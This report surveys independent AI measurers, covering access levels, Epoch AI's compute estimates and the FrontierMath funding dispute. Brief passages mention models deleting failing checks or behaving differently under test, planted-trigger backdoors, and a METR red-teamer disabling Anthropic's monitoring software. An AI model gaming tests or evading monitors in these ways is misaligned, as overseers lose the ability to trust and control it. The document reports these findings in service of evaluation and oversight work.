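# Nonprofits and Academic Consortia as Independent Measurers of AI Capability

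## What independent measurers do and what they depend on

An independent measurer of AI is an organization outside AI companies and governments that measures what AI systems can do or how risky they are. Nonprofits, university groups and consortia do much of this work. They estimate how much computing went into a model, write and run tests, and score companies on what they disclose. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some also act as third-party evaluators, testing a particular company's model or checking its safety claims, with or without the company's help.

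### Why outsiders measure at all

AI companies test their own models, and in some ways they are better placed to do so than anyone else, because they have the models first and employ most of the experts in frontier AI safety (Fortune, 2026). But they choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained at an October 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, one of the organisers.

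The companies' results are hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) looked at three of the most detailed company reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details on chemical and biological misuse that the other two left out. Coding scores are also hard to compare. All three companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in their announcements. People compared the scores even though OpenAI reported results on 477 of the tasks, while Anthropic ran all 500 from Claude 4 onwards and changed the number of attempts it averaged between releases.

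*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-testing falls short because developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems and their safety staff work under pressure to approve releases on schedule. As evidence that outside scrutiny helps, it cites tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. Some of the paper's authors have a stake in this conclusion because they work at METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, all of which assess AI from outside. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own association, accepts a milder version of the argument. It describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, with the right mix depending partly on how much expertise a company already has.

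Governments do some of the measuring themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of this work, because they struggle to hire and keep specialists and to adapt as fast as the industry moves. They also think it is dangerous to give one institution all the oversight power, though they want governments to set the rules and supervise private auditors. Governments seem to expect to need help. NAAIMES, a network on AI measurement whose ten members include the UK, the US, Kenya and the European Union, wrote its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for third-party evaluators.

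### The kinds of body and the things they measure

METR is a research nonprofit, with its own staff and donors, that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of companies' risk assessments, and a study of four companies' internal models. University groups do similar work. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, for instance, runs many language models through a common set of tests called Holistic Evaluation of Language Models.

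In a membership consortium, organisations build tests together. MLCommons is the main example, and its members include companies whose products it tests. An authors' coalition is a looser group in which many researchers each contribute questions to one test and sign one paper. Close to a thousand contributors created Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, this way.

Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI do work that overlaps with that of commercial testers, but they answer to their governments. The commercial tester Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on many models and ranks them, depends on keeping its customers.

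These bodies measure four kinds of things, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. The first kind is inputs, the resources used to make a model. The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which the nonprofit Epoch AI estimates for hundreds of models. Training compute gives some indication of ability, but two models with the same compute can differ greatly. Scores on tasks measure ability more directly, but only as far as the tasks cover it.

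It is harder to establish how dangerous a model is in a given domain. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may or may not help an untrained person grow one, and finding out requires an experiment with people. Measurers assess company disclosure by checking what companies publish against a list. A company could do well on such a list by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

### Benchmarks, and how their scores go wrong

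A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A typical one, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level science questions. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has paid for several benchmarks, reported that experts with doctorates had scored 69.7% on it and OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.7%. When all the leading models score near the top, a benchmark no longer shows which is better, and somebody has to write a harder one.

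Building a benchmark can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models, described a request for a "hard mode" version of a cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

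A high score may also reflect contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data. If a company trains a model on a public web page that contains a benchmark's answer key, the model can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when everyone scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

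The usual defence against contamination is a held-out set, test problems that the measurer keeps from model developers. Suppose a group writes 400 problems, publishes 300 and keeps 100 private. If a model does much better on the published problems than on equally hard private ones, contamination is the likely reason. Open Philanthropy asked people applying for benchmark grants to measure this gap. The defence is weaker when a model runs on a company's servers, because the measurer has to send the private problems there and trust the company not to train on them.

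Scores can also come out too low when elicitation is weak. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and computing time. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, the same model did significantly better after METR changed the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In tests for danger, underestimating a model is the more worrying error, because a low score could come from either weak elicitation or a harmless model.

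Too much tuning causes the opposite mistake, because a tester who keeps adjusting the prompts can fit them to the particular questions. As a starting point, NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into three groups: two to five for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back for the final run. It lists failure to keep the tuning and final questions separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also warns that models may look up answers online, delete the checks they are failing, or behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.

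### The steps of access

How much an independent measurer can do depends on what the AI company provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that companies can grant or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time. In practice, companies tend to grant these together, in levels.

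Public information, such as papers, company reports, prices and news of data centres, is the lowest level of access. Anyone can use it without asking, and it is enough to estimate training compute or score how much companies disclose. But it leaves out whatever a company chose not to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of a company's test results usually cannot see the exact test conditions or tell whether someone softened or dropped a bad finding.

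Next comes the public interface, the chat window or programming connection that ordinary customers use. Most evaluators were still working at this level in December 2025, by the same paper's account. A measurer here can run its own tests, and others can repeat them. METR still does a good deal of its work this way: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, drew on tests of public models. But safety filters can mask what the underlying model is able to do, and limits on the number of queries can leave too few runs for reliable statistics. And the model is already out, so a finding of danger comes after the decision it should have informed. (Models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, are an exception to some of this, since anyone can download and inspect them.)

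Pre-deployment access lets a measurer warn of dangers before a model is released. The company may also supply a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or show the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is still black-box access if the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, or the ability to train the model further. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. The difference matters because some hidden behaviours, such as harmful conduct set off by a planted trigger, are very hard to find by asking the model questions.

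Time is often the tighter limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. A company may also keep changing a model after the testers finish. Tests tied to a release leave out systems that the company uses only in-house.

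Some measurements require access to a company's internal models and documents. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Relying on documents has a weakness, because they are the company's own account of itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, so the reviewers had little chance to notice anything the report left out.

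The last step is embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's and can follow a question through its systems. A METR researcher spent some weeks doing this at Anthropic in early 2026, acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Reviewing documents probably would not have revealed this weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the terms well short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

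At this level, most of the withheld information is available to the measurer but not to the public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other AI developers.

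Deeper access lets measurers draw better-informed conclusions, but fewer people can check them, and opinions differ on whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues think it is, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, as in a financial audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Brundage and colleagues also say that audits need meaningful standards to audit against. Cotra's objection is strongest for questions such as loss of control and much weaker for something like a compute figure, which an insider only has to confirm.

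### Three senses of independence

People who argue about whether a measurer is independent often mean different things by the word. Financial independence is about whether the measurer's income, or its staff's wealth, depends on the company it measures. Informational independence is about whether the measurer can get or produce the evidence it needs, and verify it, without the company's permission. Editorial independence is about who decides what the public gets to read. Anthropic's own definition starts with financial independence; for example, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company.

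A measurer can have one kind of independence without the others. Someone who tests public models with grant money can publish anything but sees only what a customer sees. For the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove non-public information from the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers formally had almost no editorial independence, but in practice they were limited more by having only one document to work from.

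Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms protect Apollo's right to its conclusions better than its control over the supporting evidence.

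A measurer's dependence on companies can go beyond its contract terms. The four companies in METR's spring study had no right to approve the public report, although each could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR disclosed that its need for good relations with companies had affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgments. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these omissions only because METR volunteered the information. Its later work suggests that it is still willing to disagree with companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed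 an early warning threshold.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. An evaluator must be free to judge and publish, and must also have the means to run and repeat its tests and to keep going over time. The paper describes a 2025 exercise in which Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model. By this standard, who supplies a measurer's computing matters as much as who pays its salaries. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can take them back.

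## Epoch AI's estimates of training compute

AI companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so Epoch AI estimates it from public information. (Epoch also has paying clients and writes tests, among them the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.)

Leading models often take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. An error of 20% in an estimate that large hardly matters, but an error of a factor of three can matter a good deal, mainly because several governments have written rules that apply only above a particular amount of training compute.

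### Two ways to count

When a developer states the total, Epoch records it. Otherwise it mostly uses two methods that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out in 2022. The first works from the design of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it reads, typically a word or part of one. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about four more operations per parameter, for the total of six in the formula. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens count each time.

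Meta published both of the numbers needed for its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

operations ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend some of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills in its database, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50% and works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer had said that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which can do 125 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Epoch assumed that format and 30% utilisation, and got 8.1 × 10^21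 operations. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been two thirds higher.

Epoch prefers the first method when it has the details, because it usually has to guess utilisation. In one analysis of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. The number format can matter even more. The developers of the medical model MedBERT said they trained it for a week on one V100, but didn't give the format or say whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch estimates that these missing details alone could change its compute estimate by a factor of four.

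### How the guesses compound

Meta published Llama's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. If Meta had published neither, and an outsider's estimate of each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the range for training compute would run from a quarter of the central estimate to four times it, or about 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. That range extends from below the European Union's legal threshold to above California's.

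If the two errors were independent, they would often partly cancel, and the combined error would be closer to a factor of 2.7. But they may well not be. An outsider who doesn't know the token count can infer it from the parameter count by assuming that the developer chose an efficient ratio between the two. Someone who overestimates the model's size by a factor of two will then overestimate the amount of training text by the same factor, making the compute estimate four times too high.

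Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. If an eighth of the parameters are active, an estimate based on the full number is eight times too high.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch falls back on inferring its training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve relating compute to score across models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. Developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to last year's models will overestimate the compute of a more efficient new one. Epoch tried to reduce this error when it applied the method to leading language models from 2024, by fitting the curves only to models at least about as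 efficient as the Llama 3 family. This helps as long as the unknown model isn't much more efficient than those in the sample.

### The database and its growth rates

Epoch AI publishes its estimates in a database of models from 1950 onwards. According to Epoch's *AI scaling* page, the database covered more than 3,700 models as of its 24 November 2026 update. Epoch explains how it reached its figures in notes on individual entries, and asks readers to report mistakes.

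Each entry carries one of three labels. Epoch intends "Confident" to mean a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is about 31. The label reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. GPT-4 is labeled Speculative because Epoch had to rely on secondhand reporting of its training time and hardware. A Speculative estimate of 10^26 covers a range from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which includes models below every current threshold and models larger than any Epoch has confirmed.

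The growth rates are better established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's earlier report, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, found a similar rate for 2010 to May 2024.

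Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* corrected an estimate from OpenAI, which had calculated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold each year. Using about ten times as much data, the paper put the doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold growth each year.

The growth trend in Epoch's estimates is good evidence about the industry even when the estimate for a particular model is little better than a guess. If every estimate were three times too high, the growth rate would be the same. If only the newest estimates were three times too high and those from six years earlier were right, a true rate of about 4.2 times a year would look like five, and 4.2 is still within Epoch's published interval.

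### Compute thresholds in law, and Epoch's part in them

Governments have used training compute to decide which models deserve special attention, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Epoch's database puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its headline figure can differ from the legal one for the same model.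 *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Little documentary evidence links Epoch AI's data to the thresholds in the three laws. None of the legal texts credits a dataset for its threshold. The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refer to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, as evidence that AI capabilities had advanced, not as the source of 10^26. Epoch did argue for the kind of disclosure that would support such thresholds. Its *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to publish their training totals, partly because this would provide "a tangible lever" for regulation.

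Even if an expert report behind one of these laws cited Epoch, that would not show that Epoch's data determined the threshold. California could have taken its figure from the federal order, which used the same one. The thresholds are also round powers of ten, so a drafter choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 needs to know only roughly how much compute the leading models used, and could have learned that from Epoch, from other outside estimates or privately from the companies.

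Epoch's influence is easier to see in the debate over how many models a given threshold would cover. Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models to exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, depending on the scenario. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), projects 45 to 148 models above that threshold by the end of 2028 (median 81), and 103 to 306 above the European threshold (median 165). A regulator who expects a handful of models may not hire enough people to deal with a hundred. The same forecast considers thresholds that move with the largest training run at the time, which would keep the number of covered models down. Such a rule would depend more heavily on good estimates, because overestimating the largest run would raise the threshold and exempt some models.

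### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates were, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

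*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows how one outside estimate, not Epoch's, went wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who posts his own estimates of training runs there, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement, he revised his guess about the model's size and training data. The first formula gives the following totals for his old and new assumptions.

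| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov's revised estimate makes the model about 30% smaller and halves the ratio of text to parameters. Together these changes cut the estimated compute by a factor of four, because the parameter count affects the total both directly and through the amount of text. The hardware method gives the same reduction. Nesov had assumed about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing in an 8-bit number format, and now thinks it may have been 25,000 chips' worth in a 16-bit format, at which an H100 runs half as fast. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because he adjusted both sets of assumptions to fit a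 limit that Anthropic had just announced.

Nesov's error is not evidence about Epoch AI's accuracy. Epoch thought that, in overall computing, Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in 2025. That is consistent with Kaplan's statement, but comparing two companies' overall computing is much easier than estimating the compute of a particular model.

Kaplan's statement gives a ceiling for most models but no figure for each, so it can't settle how well Epoch does on particular models. Any Speculative estimate up to about 3 × 10^27 has an error range that reaches below 10^26, so even an estimate thirty times the ceiling could count as a success by Epoch's definition. The word "typically" should worry estimators more. If their errors were random, about half of the estimates would be too low. When most are too high, the estimators probably share a wrong assumption.

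The most likely explanation is efficiency. Kaplan also wrote that the recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from better algorithms. Outsiders who assumed from Claude models' high rankings that they needed as much compute as their rivals would have overestimated it. Epoch's method of inferring compute from benchmark scores has the same weakness, although Kaplan's remark doesn't show how much this affected Epoch's entries for Claude.

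Spending would have misled them too. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in a 16-bit format, so at 40% utilisation a training run at the California threshold of 10^26 operations would take around 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $140 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's spending. Most of the rest could go on serving customers and on experiments without adding to any model's training total. Epoch had already estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

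### What a threshold misses

A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is. The definition counts compute from all of training, and so does Anthropic's figure, which the company clarified includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Europe's threshold of 10^25 probably still covers many of these models, though Kaplan added that in many cases the total was considerably less than 10^26.

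California's legislators partly anticipated this problem. In SB 53's findings, they warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. They seem not to have expected models that advance the frontier to fall below the compute threshold so soon. The state has since begun to consider changes. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make it matter less whether a model falls above or below a compute threshold.

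People disagree about how much this weakens the case for regulating compute. To backslashN it looks like very bad news for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, because a group might build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be monitored. Nesov thinks it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan spoke only of most of the year's models, and the largest, which Anthropic sells as Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. But Nesov's own figures illustrate how a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and techniques discovered since then make training three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. A threshold set to cover models of that ability would have to fall by a factor of three to keep covering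 them.

Nesov's argument is more persuasive, at least for now. A compute threshold still works as an easy first filter, since a company knows its own total and very large runs remain rare. It works badly as the only test of whether a model deserves scrutiny, and outside estimates don't fix that. With an error of a factor of ten, Epoch could notice that a company had reported a hundredth of its real total, but it could not tell a regulator whether a model had used 8 × 10^25 operations or 1.2 × 10^26.

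Outsiders would have less evidence for estimating the measures that now compete with compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it further to be a useful assistant. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit but is keen to work on shared measures. Nobody can estimate loss from chip counts and press reports, and customers can't measure it because they have access only to the finished product, not the raw model. Outsiders also can't work out how a company divides its computing between uses, which Anthropic began to publish in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company, which would give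 them better numbers than Epoch's, but Anthropic would have to agree to the terms.

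## FrontierMath, a benchmark funded by a company it tested

Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute without anyone's permission, but it needed a sponsor to build FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. OpenAI funded the work, and Epoch later tested OpenAI's models. The public learned of the funding on the day OpenAI used the benchmark to promote a new model, and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems found out after that.

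### Problems a computer can grade

More than 60 mathematicians created FrontierMath's problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems were new and unpublished, which should keep them out of training data. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The first three tiers originally had 300 problems, and Epoch added 50 as Tier 4 in 2025. It has published 12 of the 350 as samples.

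A model has to supply an answer but no proof. It can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Epoch's software marks the answer right or wrong. Guessing scores about zero, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated algebraic expressions.

Automatic grading lets Epoch test dozens of models without paying mathematicians to read each solution. But a model can get credit for an answer based on a pattern it couldn't prove. And if the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

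### OpenAI's undisclosed role

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 with a paper that did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of the paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians had known nothing about OpenAI's involvement. The contractor wrote that most of them had believed their problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them. Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Besiroglu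 also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them.

Epoch soon gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owns them. It has all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising as a held-out set. Epoch can test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

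Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November release and got an answer in time for the o3 announcement, so OpenAI effectively decided when people would learn who had funded the benchmark.

Many contributors didn't know that an AI company was paying for their work, which reflects worse on Epoch than on OpenAI. The contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI, but it never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Some might have declined to take part had they known.

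### What the held-out problems can show

A verbal promise not to train on the problems is hard to check because outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. His statement goes further than the promise but is no easier to check.

The held-out set lets Epoch check for contamination without relying on OpenAI's word. Epoch can compare how OpenAI's models score on problems whose solutions the company has and on problems whose solutions it lacks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January that he believed OpenAI's December score for o3, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, which it was still developing.

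Epoch has since reported such comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, while Epoch withheld the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. The table combines these results with earlier ones from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

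| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant and saw no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. Those conclusions are fair, but the test is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from −5 to 25 points, so the data are consistent with either no advantage or a large one.

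On Tier 4, by contrast, scores were higher on the held-out problems, probably because those problems happened to be easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a modest advantage from having the solutions. Epoch could check whether the held-out problems are easier by comparing how rival companies' models do on the two sets, since those companies have seen neither.

OpenAI could also, in principle, defeat the check in Tiers 1–3. It has the held-out problems but not their solutions, and it could pay mathematicians to solve them. At a few days per problem, one person could solve all 53 in several months, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

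A company can also benefit from the problems without training on them, by running each experimental version of a model on the benchmark and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Those changes would probably help on the held-out problems too, so comparing scores on the two sets wouldn't reveal the practice. McAleese's statement, if true, rules this out for o1 and o3, but the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training.

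A problem can also be easier than its author intended for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's access. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### Epoch's own test of o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). There are more ordinary explanations than cheating for the drop from the 25% OpenAI had claimed.

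In the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better scaffolding or more computing time per problem. They also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch. That difference can't explain the whole gap in scores, because if Epoch's set contained all of OpenAI's problems and o3 failed all 110 extra ones, 25% on the smaller set would still be about 16% on the larger.

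The model had also changed. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. The foundation also wrote that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

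In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone at Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had already announced a score of 10% or less for both o3 and the smaller o3-mini, along with a score of 25% or more for each. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% when the model could use Python, and Epoch measured 11%. The commenter didn't know how OpenAI had got the higher scores, but was fairly sure that no customer could reproduce them.

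In later tests, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run, but over 32 runs it solved 46% at least once. A developer with a good way of choosing among many attempts can therefore report a much higher score than a customer will get on the first try.

So the 25% score was probably real, but it described a system that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Epoch's test was valuable because it measured the product people could buy. It also showed that the contract allowed Epoch to publish a score less than half the one its sponsor had announced.

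### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and allowed for an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems and raised the scores of several OpenAI models that had deserved credit.

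The true error rate was far higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all. It released version 2 on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. The new version has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

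Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same. The original version therefore ranked models by mathematical ability reasonably well, but its scores were a poor measure of how good they were.

In October 2025, Epoch pooled 127 runs of various models and found that they had solved 57% of the unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It estimated that even many more attempts wouldn't raise this above 70%, and concluded that around 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. The audit later found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, which leaves 57% sound. The match may be partly a coincidence, since a model could still get the point on a faulty problem if the fault didn't affect the stored answer. But many of the problems that had seemed too hard for the models probably went unsolved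 because of errors in the test.

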